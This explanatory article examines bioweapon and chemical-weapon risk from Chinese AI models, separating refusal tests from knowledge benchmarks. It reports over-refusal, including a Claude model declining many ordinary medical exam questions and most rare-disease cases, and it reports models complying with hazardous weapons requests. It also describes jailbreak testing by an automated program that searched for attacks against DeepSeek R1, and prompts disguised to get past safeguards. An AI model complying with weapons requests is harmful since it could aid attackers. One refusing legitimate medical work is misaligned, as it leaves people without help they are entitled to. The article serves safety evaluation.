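# Biological and chemical weapons risk from Chinese AI models: capability or missing refusals?

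## What do refusal tests and capability tests each show?

Biological and chemical weapons risk from AI models is the possibility that a language model gives someone help towards such a weapon that they could not easily have found elsewhere. Since early 2025, much of the worry has centred on models from Chinese developers, after testers reported that several of them answered requests that the American models with the strongest safeguards refuse. Those reports often mix claims about the models' knowledge with claims about how readily they answer. These need different tests, and a model that looks alarming on one can look harmless on the other.

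Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek is the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, set off the largest one-day loss by a single company in US stock market history. Alibaba makes the Qwen family, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM. Most of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) treats this openness as a defining feature of Chinese AI development, and it has attracted users. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. But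 Alibaba's top-tier "Max" models had no public weights until Qwen3.8-Max, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) noted. A model without public weights is available only as a hosted service, through the developer's app or programming interface, where the developer can add its own filters.

### Refusal training and what it leaves behind

A language model gains its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. The developer then teaches it to behave as an assistant. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests, is part of this later stage.

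Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American developer trained its open-weight model Beam to refuse harmful requests. Reflection first gave a model the company's safety policy and had it write reasoning and answers to harmful and harmless requests. A second model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then trained Beam on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that Beam had to reason its way to a refusal unaided. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded Beam for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

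That procedure does not delete what the model learned earlier about virology or chemistry. To remove that knowledge, a developer would have to filter the pretraining text. Reflection filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but it leaves filtering for particular hazards to future models. As one would expect, Beam refused more high-risk biology requests than eleven of the twelve other open models Reflection tested, and it also scored highest of the thirteen on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens.

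### Four terms and a harmless example

Suppose a magicians' club runs a chatbot and has trained it to keep card tricks secret. In a *refusal test*, a tester would send the chatbot a hundred requests to explain a trick and count how many it declines. The share it declines is its refusal rate, and answering a request is called *compliance*. The tester usually doesn't need to know whether the explanations are right.

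*Capability* is what the model knows or can do. A *capability test* of the chatbot might be a quiz about card handling, with questions that the club doesn't mind being public. When the questions and reference answers are fixed, the quiz is a knowledge benchmark, and human specialists' score on it is the expert baseline.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, the club could give forty beginners a week to learn a trick, half with the chatbot and half with only books and the internet, and have a panel score the performances. Few such experiments have been done on biological tasks because they are slow, expensive and ethically constrained.

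*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and sources already make possible. If ten other chatbots explain a technique equally well, an eleventh adds little, even if it helps far more than a library would. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Reflection judged Beam's release acceptable because it found no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models, which is a weaker claim than finding no danger.

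### Four kinds of model

Knowledge and refusal can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| The model... | Refusal test | Capability test | What a hazardous request brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows and refuses | High refusal rate | High score, unless it refuses test questions as well | Nothing, for as long as the refusal holds |
| knows and answers | Low refusal rate | High score | Accurate help |
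| does not know and refuses | High refusal rate | Low score | Nothing, and little to gain from getting past the refusal |
| does not know and answers | Low refusal rate | Low score | A fluent answer that is wrong or empty |

A refusal test shows whether a model answers hazardous requests, but not what it knows. A model that answers 95 of 100 such requests may give accurate information or make things up. A capability test measures the model's knowledge without showing how it would respond to someone with bad intentions. Placing a model in one row of the table therefore requires both tests on that model.

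Capability tests give only provisional evidence of what a model can do, because they mostly ask about related matters, such as laboratory troubleshooting, rather than for the dangerous material itself. Readers have to infer the rest. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) argues that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a strong score is "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks practically always leave out complications of the real task.

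### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Many knowledge benchmarks use a program to compare responses with an answer key, and the program marks refusals as wrong answers. This makes a model that refuses questions look less knowledgeable than it is. Reflection scored three of its four biology knowledge benchmarks this way and did not count refusals separately.

Refusals can lower a model's score on a capability test, even when the subject is ordinary medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Fable 5, from the American developer Anthropic, scored 79.7%, while two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. But Fable 5 had declined 222 of the questions, or 17.4%. It scored 96.6% on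 those it answered, which is at least as good as the others.

If a model gets a share *a* of all questions right and refuses a share *r*, its accuracy on the questions it answered is *a* / (1 − *r*). Reflection's fourth knowledge benchmark, World-Class Biology, has 96 difficult research questions and does count refusals. Beam scored 37.9% and refused 4.9% of the time, so its accuracy on answered questions is 0.379 / 0.951, or about 39.8%. The published percentages fit 109 correct answers and 14 refusals in 288 attempts (three runs of 96 questions), which gives 109 correct out of 274 answered. The adjustment adds less than two points but moves Beam from eighth place among the thirteen models to sixth.

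Beam's refusal rate was the second-highest in that group, which included eight Chinese models, so the same correction would barely change most of the Chinese scores. It matters far more when a Chinese model is compared with an American one that has strong safeguards. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) found that three Claude models each refused more than half of their attempts at a DNA-design task, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 seldom refused anything. An analyst who scored those refusals as failures would conclude that the Chinese models were more skilled, when part of the gap came from refusal training.

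The corrected figure assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the answered ones, but no one observed its answers to the refused questions. The data establish only a range, from *a* if the model would have got every refused question wrong to *a* + *r* if it would have got every one right. For Beam on World-Class Biology, the range is about 38% to about 43%, which is narrow enough to ignore. For Fable 5 on MedQA, it is about 80% to about 97%.

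Refused questions are also not a random sample. On MedQA, preclinical, basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45.1% of those it answered. Most of the refused questions do not seem to have been hard, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused cases more neutrally, it answered 104 and named the right disease first in 39.4% of those, against 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full set. They caution that the 104 cases are a self-selected sample, so the result does not show that Fable 5 is better at diagnosis.

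When accuracy is calculated only on the questions a model answers, models that refuse different questions are in effect scored on different tests. Reflection gives this warning about its own World-Class Biology figures. The problem is worse for hazardous biology, because a model with safeguards is most likely to refuse the questions closest to weapons work. Its accuracy then covers only the questions that matter least for the risk.

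### When a wrong answer counts as compliance

The opposite error arises in refusal tests. A typical example is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that later sections rely on. It scores a response by whether it contains the substance of what the user requested, without assessing accuracy or completeness. A model that confidently invents a procedure therefore gets the same mark as one that supplies a working procedure. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an "upper bound on information access".

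The same ignorance can also look like caution. The BioTIER rules count a response as a refusal if it gives generic or adjacent information instead of the substance of what was asked. A model that knows little and answers vaguely will therefore look cautious, while one that knows equally little but makes up specifics will look dangerous. Some researchers try to separate ignorance from caution. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between "cannot" refusals, which reflect the limits of a model's ability, and "should not" refusals, which reflect policy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a general safety test for systems that look up documents before answering, labels refusals on safety grounds separately from those that cite insufficient information.

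Models can also respond in ways that fall between a clean refusal and full compliance. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in matched sets of three that differed only in how risky the biological target was. On the riskiest targets, nine of the 18 models they classed as frontier systems hedged and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

A refusal rate is also less fixed than a knowledge score. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings of the standing instruction that precedes the user's request, on a smaller set of 36 prompts and five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, including DeepSeek R1. A single refusal rate for DeepSeek therefore describes its behavior under one particular instruction, and perhaps through one particular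 service.

### Grading the answers themselves

To avoid both errors, testers could put hazardous requests to a model, keep every answer, and have specialists grade each one for accuracy, completeness and practical use to the person asking. The specialists would also grade answers from comparison models and what a competent searcher finds online in the same time. A model would score high only if it had the knowledge and included it in its answers, so one that answered every request but got the content wrong would score near zero.

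Grading the accuracy of hazardous answers is feasible in principle. *RAG-Safety-Bench* already does a version of this for general safety topics, counting a response as accurate only if it conveys the specific content of a reference unsafe answer. For weapons, however, the reference answer would itself be correct weapons guidance, which somebody has to write, store and show to graders. Reflection ran into this problem when it commissioned a rubric for marking plans that novices had drawn up with a model's help. The specialists deliberately left several key indicators out of the rubric so that it would not itself be hazardous. Publishing the scores is also risky, since a malicious user could use a ranking of models by the accuracy of their hazardous answers to choose which one to download.

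Safety concerns explain only some of the gaps in what is published about these tests. Ho and Berg examined the published biological-risk evaluations of eight developers in June 2025 and found that even the more detailed ones left out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores on a trial. They also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test lightly or report little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. They found no published biological-risk evaluations from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Marshall and colleagues list grading answer quality as one of the next steps for BioTIER, and for now they share their data only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research.

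## What did the alarming tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models find?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, its American competitor Anthropic and two security companies had published worrying claims about the model's safeguards, and a company that builds benchmarks followed in June. Nearly all of these tests measured whether R1 would answer harmful requests. Only Anthropic also reported on whether R1 had dangerous capabilities, and it concluded that R1 did not.

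### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *ChinaTalk* in an episode dated 5 February 2025 that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks (Schneider, 2025). According to the transcript, he said that the DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", although they might be later that year or the next.

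Amodei attributed the result to DeepSeek's model refusing less, not to its knowing more. He didn't give a refusal rate, the number of questions, the comparison models or the version of the DeepSeek model. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, partly because of DeepSeek's progress. But he told Schneider that releasing a model's weights is not a concern if the model is not very powerful, so by his own account the missing refusals mattered little at the time.

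Anthropic supplied some figures seven months later, after Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, testified to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 10 September, he submitted written answers to members' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), covering the original R1 and R1-0528, an update from May 2025. Anthropic had given R1-0528 a set of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which specialists had rated as "concerning", and compared its refusals with those of Claude 4 models.

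| Model | Refused | Refusal rate | 95% interval | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 17% | 7% to 36% | 20 |
| One Claude 4 result | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% | 11 |
| Other Claude 4 result | 12 of 24 | 50% | 31% to 69% | 12 |

The intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method) are the ranges of underlying refusal rates compatible with the results. They are wide because there were so few questions, but the gap between R1-0528 and the Claude models is probably real. If these models had the same underlying refusal rate, a gap as wide as 4 against 13 would arise in about 1.5% of such tests, and one as wide as 4 against 12 in about 3%.

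The Claude models still answered about half of the questions. Representative Haley Stevens, whose question prompted these figures, had written that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", which Clark's figures don't support. R1-0528 answered eight or nine more of the 24 questions than Claude did, a meaningful difference but far smaller than that between a model that always refuses and one that always answers. Some of the questions may have had legitimate uses that justified answering them, or Claude's safeguards may have had gaps. Clark did not say which, and he did not report whether anyone had checked the accuracy of the answers.

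Clark's answers also contain the only capability evidence from this first wave of tests. R1-0528 showed "limited progress" on Anthropic's biodefense evaluations and performed about as well as the original R1. He wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", but warned that they often complied with harmful requests and could help attackers where better-safeguarded models would refuse.

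Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and might be expected to exaggerate the danger, which makes its reassuring conclusion more believable. But it also had some incentive to find that DeepSeek trailed American developers, because Clark argued that export controls were holding DeepSeek back. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because he published neither the biodefense questions nor the scores.

### Cisco's 100 percent

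The most striking result came from a test that had little to do with weapons. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 and published their results on 31 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 2 February that R1 had failed every test, giving out "recipes for chemical concoctions" among other things.

Cisco drew the 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists chemical or biological harm among its subjects. Fifty prompts averages about seven per category, so the chemical and biological part of the test was probably very small.

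The researchers used an automated program that searched for a way to get each request past R1's safeguards (a jailbreak), and they reported the share of requests for which the program succeeded. Software detected refusals, and people checked the successes. The 100% figure therefore means that the program got an affirmative answer to every request, not that R1 would have answered every plainly worded request or that its answers were correct.

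According to ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, the program also succeeded on 96% of requests with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, 86% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 and Llama differed by only two requests out of 50. If the two models were equally easy to attack, a gap at least that wide would still occur about half the time.

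ITPro gives 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Capacity gives 36%. The higher figure is probably right, since SecurityWeek reported that every model other than R1 and o1 fell between 36% and 96%. ITPro may have confused the figure with Claude's average outside the cybercrime category, which it also gives as about 26%.

One online commenter claimed that R1, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o all did equally badly in the chemical and biological category. This is plausible for Llama, which withstood the program on only two of the 50 requests across all categories. The overall results are weaker evidence for GPT-4o, which withstood it on seven requests that could have been in any category. Even if the claim is right, it rests on a handful of requests per model.

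Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the training methods to the result, and the test was not designed to find any. Cisco also has a commercial interest. In its post, it recommends that businesses buy third-party safeguards and describes the test method as similar to the one in its AI Defense product.

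### The mustard gas answer

The other security company, Enkrypt AI, did report on weapons, in *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), published on 19 February. According to the report, R1 was 3.5 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. Its one example was R1's detailed explanation of how sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, interacts with DNA, which Enkrypt AI called "a clear biosecurity threat".

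The example is weak evidence of danger. Sulfur mustard is a chemical agent, not a biological one, and doctors and pharmacologists learn how it damages DNA from standard textbooks. Related compounds became some of the first chemotherapy drugs because they also damage DNA. Knowing how a poison injures cells does not tell anyone how to make, obtain or use it. The answer shows that R1 will discuss a chemical weapon, but most medical libraries hold the same information.

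The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It would be the same if R1 had produced CBRN content in 70% of tests and the other models in 20%, or if those rates had been 7% and 2%. The summary gives percentages for bias, harmful content and cybersecurity, but for CBRN it gives neither percentages nor the number of prompts. The comparison models, o1 and Claude 3 Opus, were also both closed American models, so the ratio can't show whether R1 was unusual among open-weight models. Cisco's Llama result makes that comparison important.

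Enkrypt AI's other figures show how much these rates depend on the method. The company got past R1's safeguards in 45% of its harmful-content tests, while Cisco had reported 100% for the same model a few weeks earlier. Each company chose its own requests and attacks, so neither number is R1's overall failure rate.

### FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, is the most detailed of these tests and has the most weapons prompts. It tested 26 models on 500 prompts about national security and public safety. The researchers, most of them at the American company Scale AI, had human testers write the prompts in March and April 2025 and disguise each one to get past safeguards. Of the 500 prompts, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives (CBRNE). Only 37 of these are chemical and 30 biological. The largest group,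 65, concerns explosives.

The grading is more careful than Cisco's. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it includes specific instructions. The questions are meant to identify help beyond what a person could easily get elsewhere. Three AI models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority decides. A response's score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and a model's risk score is the average over all its responses.

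R1's CBRNE risk score of 77.24 therefore means that its responses contained, on average, about three-quarters of the harmful features on the lists, not that it answered 77% of the prompts. Knight and colleagues also paired each prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and counted refusals, to check whether models were refusing everything on the subject.

| Model | Developer | CBRNE risk score (lower is safer) | Harmless CBRNE prompts refused |
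|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 77.2 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | 65.7 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (latest version) | Google | 65.4 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 61.8 | 1.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | 61.8 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 49.4 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23.3 | 4.4% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 14.0 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 11.0 | 27.8% |

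R1 had the highest score of the 26 models, by about 12 points. But two closed American models were further apart, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring more than 50 points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Claude also refused 50 of the 180 harmless prompts, while R1 refused none.

The score of 77.2 covers all 180 CBRNE prompts, so explosives count for almost as much as chemical and biological weapons together. Knight and colleagues also break the results into ten subject areas. R1 scored above 80 in several of them, and most models did poorly on biology, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.16. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Fortress*, which adds a private set of prompts, R1 still had the highest risk score among more than 50 models in September 2026, at 74.39.

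The testers wrote the prompts without using R1 or any Qwen model. They looked for wordings that succeeded on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a group of other developers, with roughly equal shares for each of the five. Prompts written to beat a model tend to work better on it and its relatives, so if anything this should have made the American models' results worse, but R1 still scored worst.

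The scores don't reliably show whether the answers were correct. The three AI judges agreed with human graders on 88% of the CBRNE questions, but most of the human graders were not specialists. They included people with degrees in literature, journalism and criminal justice, along with at least one medical doctor, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked deep knowledge of the subjects. As with BioTIER, a model that gave convincing but invented details could therefore score as high as one that gave accurate ones.

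FORTRESS and Cisco's test also gave different results for the comparison models. Llama 3.1 405B failed 96% of the time under Cisco's program, almost as often as R1, but on FORTRESS it scored close to o3 and more than 50 points below R1. A likely reason is that Cisco's program could search for an attack that worked on each model, whereas FORTRESS gives every model the same fixed prompts. If so, Llama's safeguards stopped most of the fixed prompts but usually failed against a program that kept searching, while R1's stopped few attacks of either kind. How much safer Llama is than R1 would then depend on how hard the user tries to get around the safeguards.

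### What R1 does refuse

A Chinese test points to a narrower gap in R1's refusal training than the total absence these results might suggest. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and its predecessor V3 on questions in Chinese. The researchers work for the telecoms company China Unicom, and they cite Cisco's and Enkrypt AI's results as a reason for doing the test. They took their five categories from a Chinese government standard for generative AI services, and none of them is about biological or chemical weapons.

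R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions and V3 refused 59.8%. R1's refusal rate varied widely by category. It refused 94% of questions about "violation of values", a category from the Chinese standard, but only 32% of questions about discrimination. R1 can therefore refuse reliably in at least one area, so its answers to weapons questions look more like a gap in what DeepSeek trained it to refuse than a general inability to refuse. But Zhang and colleagues' questions differed from Anthropic's in language as well as subject, so this comparison is only suggestive.

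R1 answered about a third of the risky questions, but Zhang and colleagues recorded a harm rate of 0% for it, so counting refusals alone would have overstated the harm.

### The Qwen results are thinner

There is much less alarming evidence about Alibaba's Qwen models than about DeepSeek's. Clark's answers to Congress include results only for DeepSeek's models, and neither Cisco's nor Enkrypt AI's comparisons include a Qwen model. The main weapons-related result is Qwen 2.5 72B's FORTRESS score, which is similar to those of some Western models. Its CBRNE score of 61.83 is identical to that of Mixtral 8x22B, from the French developer Mistral, and slightly below those of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the larger set of prompts behind the Scale AI leaderboard, Qwen and Mixtral also scored almost the same across all subjects, at 56.43 and 56.06.

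Qwen models have done rather well on general safety tests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen1.5-32B refused 77.7% of the risky questions, the highest rate of any model tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) scores eight companies' models out of 1 on AIR-Bench, a broad test drawn from government regulations and company policies. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.79, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.71). Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55, R1 scored 0.48, and xAI's Grok-4, an American model, scored lowest at 0.40.

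Qwen's good general scores don't show that it is cautious about biology. The AIR-Bench summary has no separate score for weapons, and Qwen3.5 seldom refused anything on *ABC-Bench*'s DNA-design task. The results also come from different versions of Qwen. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen1.5, FORTRESS covers Qwen 2.5, AIR-Bench Qwen3 and *ABC-Bench* Qwen3.5. A claim that "Qwen" fails biosecurity tests should therefore include the version and the test.

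### Refusal evidence or capability evidence?

The table sorts the tests by what they measured. None of the published accounts describes specialists checking whether the hazardous answers were correct.

| Test | Chinese models | Prompts | Grader | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's statement in ChinaTalk, February 2025 | DeepSeek, version not given | Biological weapons; number not given | Not given | Refusal |
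| Clark, 24 questions, September 2025 | R1-0528 | 24 on biological weaponization | Not given | Refusal |
| Clark, biodefense evaluations, September 2025 | R1 and R1-0528 | Not given | Not given | Capability |
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | 50 on general harms, with an automated attack | Software, with human checks | Refusal |
| Enkrypt AI, February 2025 | R1 | CBRN; number not given | Not given | Refusal |
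| Knight and colleagues, June 2025 | R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B | 180 on CBRNE, out of 500 | Three AI judges with question lists | Refusal, plus how specific the answers were |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | R1, V3 and Qwen1.5, among others | Chinese questions on general risks | Not given | Refusal, not about weapons |
| Future of Life Institute, AIR-Bench scores, 2025 | R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5-Air | General risks | Not given | Refusal, not about weapons |

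Anthropic is the only tester here that has evidence on both refusals and capabilities for the same model. It found that R1-0528 answered most of the concerning questions, but that the model's capabilities did not amount to a materially new risk. The refusal results show that R1 does not reliably decline weapons requests. It remains unclear whether R1 knows enough for its answers to help an attacker, because Anthropic published no biodefense score for either model.

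## How much hazardous biology and chemistry do Chinese models know?

Anthropic published no biodefense scores for R1, but other testers have published knowledge benchmark results for R1 and more than a dozen other Chinese models. The strongest score well above human specialists, as do American models of similar general ability. Among 13 open-weight models in 2026, an American one, Reflection's Beam, scored highest on the benchmark closest to weapons work.

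### What the questions cover

Most of the evidence comes from five benchmarks. SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, developed four of them.

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods in virology and how to work out why an experiment failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions in the July 2026 release, 172 depend on images, so testers often use only the other 107.
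- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions of the same practical kind. They concern pathogens that biosecurity specialists chose for their potential use in weapons, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory work. It shows how well a model knows the general science underneath.
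- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about 46 research scenarios, and the model answers in its own words.

The fifth benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is public and uses ordinary four-option multiple choice. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes 1,273 biology questions on subjects such as reverse genetics and historical bioweapons cases, and 408 chemistry questions on chemical weapons and explosives. The consortium that wrote WMDP removed the most sensitive information before publication.

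All five therefore measure knowledge that sits next to weapons work, not the ability to guide someone through making a weapon.

### How the scoring works

VCT, HPCT and MBCT use exact-match scoring. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Here is an invented example:

*A loaf of bread came out dense and pale. Which of these changes are likely to help? (A) Let the dough rise for longer. (B) Bake it in a hotter oven. (C) Use half as much yeast. (D) Check that the yeast is still alive. (E) Skip the kneading.*

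The correct answer is A, B and D. A model gets one point for selecting exactly those three and nothing for any other selection, such as all five. Selecting only A and B also gets nothing, although the model judged four of the five statements correctly. The final score is the share of questions answered exactly right.

Five statements allow 31 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time under this rule, compared with 25% on WMDP.

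The rule also makes specialists look worse than they are. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, which is close to what specialists score on VCT. At 87% accuracy per statement, the chance is about 50%, close to what strong models score. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as a specialist while being only moderately more accurate on each statement.

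WCB questions are not multiple choice, so Reflection had three AI models grade each answer against a rubric and decide by majority vote. The graders were Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Reflection also tested all three, so each graded some of its own answers, though a model that favored itself would still have needed another model's vote.

On WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection took whichever letter (A, B, C or D) each model gave the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. A model can't refuse under this method, so refusal training should lower these scores less than it lowers the others. But models that normally reason before answering can't do so here.

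### How good is the human comparison?

The expert baselines vary in quality. For VCT, Ho and Berg quote the benchmark's developers, who found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. For HPCT and MBCT, SecureBio gives scores high enough to beat the median specialist, but the specialists answered only questions matched to their field, while the models had to answer all of them.

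WMDP has the weakest human baseline. Two domain experts per subject, working without outside resources, scored 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Two people are too few to represent a profession, and a chemist who can't look anything up is at a disadvantage against a model trained on most of the public literature.

### Thirteen open-weight models in 2026

Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on all of these benchmarks except the biology part of WMDP. Eight of the 13 models are Chinese: Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. Reflection used each model's highest reasoning setting and ran the SecureBio benchmarks three times per model.

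| Benchmark | Questions | Expert baseline | Leading scores | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%; Inkling 1T 55.5%; DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam 52.0%. Kimi K3 and K2.6 scored 50.5% | 52.0% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | Beam 61.0%; GLM-5.2 60.7%; Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60.0% | 61.0% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%; Qwen 3.8 Max 59.0% | 48.5% |
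| WCB | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%; Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4% | 37.9% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 43.3% | GLM-5.3 78.2%; GLM-5.2 77.5%; Kimi K3 77.0% | 62.4% |

All 13 models scored well above the expert baselines on HPCT, MBCT and WMDP chemistry. Their HPCT scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, and the lowest scores on MBCT and WMDP chemistry were 43.2% and 58.6%.

The order of the top models means little on the two pathogen-related benchmarks. On HPCT, the top five are within one percentage point of each other, a difference of one question. On VCT, GLM-5.2 leads Beam by fewer than five questions. Qwen 3.8 Max tied for third on HPCT and came second on MBCT and WCB, but was outside the top four on VCT and the top three in chemistry.

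A Chinese model came first on four of the five benchmarks. But eight of the 13 models compared were Chinese, so one would have come first on about three even if a model's origin made no difference.

Some of the gaps are too large for a few questions to explain. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored about seven points above the next group on MBCT, and Kimi K3 scored ten points above Beam on WCB. Both benchmarks test general biology rather than dangerous pathogens, and the results suggest these two are simply the strongest general models in the group. The widest gap is in chemistry, where GLM-5.3 scored almost 16 points above Beam. Beam's chemistry score may be unusually low, though, since several older American models have scored above 70%.

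Reflection competes with the Chinese developers and used this comparison to justify releasing Beam, so it had an interest in the results. High scores for the other models make Beam's marginal risk look smaller. SecureBio wrote most of the questions, but Reflection chose the comparison models and ran the tests. It did publish Beam's first place on HPCT, the least convenient result for its argument. Two other sets of tests allow a partial check of its results.

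### The 2025 models

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, reported testing 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers on WMDP and two benchmarks about laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA has multiple-choice questions about how to fix a protocol. BioLP-Bench has 800 protocols, each with a planted mistake that would ruin the experiment, and the model must find the mistake and describe it in its own words.

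| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5% | 43.3% | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 86.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.4% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 53.7% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 85.1% | 69.4% | 45.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85.2% | 79.4% | 69.4% | 37.0% |
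| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 87.1% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 30.3% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 87.7% | 71.8% | 64.8% | 45.1% |

R1 scored about as high as the best American models on both parts of WMDP. It also had the highest ProtocolQA score of all 18 models, two points below the experts. But on BioLP-Bench it scored less than half as high as o4-mini and well below the experts. R1 may have been better at recognising the right answer in a list than at finding a mistake without options to choose from, which is closer to what someone with a failed experiment would need. These results fit Clark's statement to Congress that R1-0528 had made only limited progress on Anthropic's biodefense evaluations.

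The results also suggest that much of R1's skill came from general reasoning ability. DeepSeek's V3, which is built on the same pretrained model as R1 but lacks its reasoning training, scored 48.1% on ProtocolQA against R1's 76.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise scored ten points lower on ProtocolQA with its reasoning mode off. Shanghai AI Lab found that models with stronger general capabilities tended to make fewer errors on the protocol benchmarks. It could not rule out that most of the 18 models had reached its "yellow zone", where it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. This conclusion did not single out Chinese models.

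Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared three open-weight models from 2025 in order to judge the release of a fourth, Meta's own coding model. Its tests included earlier versions of the SecureBio benchmarks.

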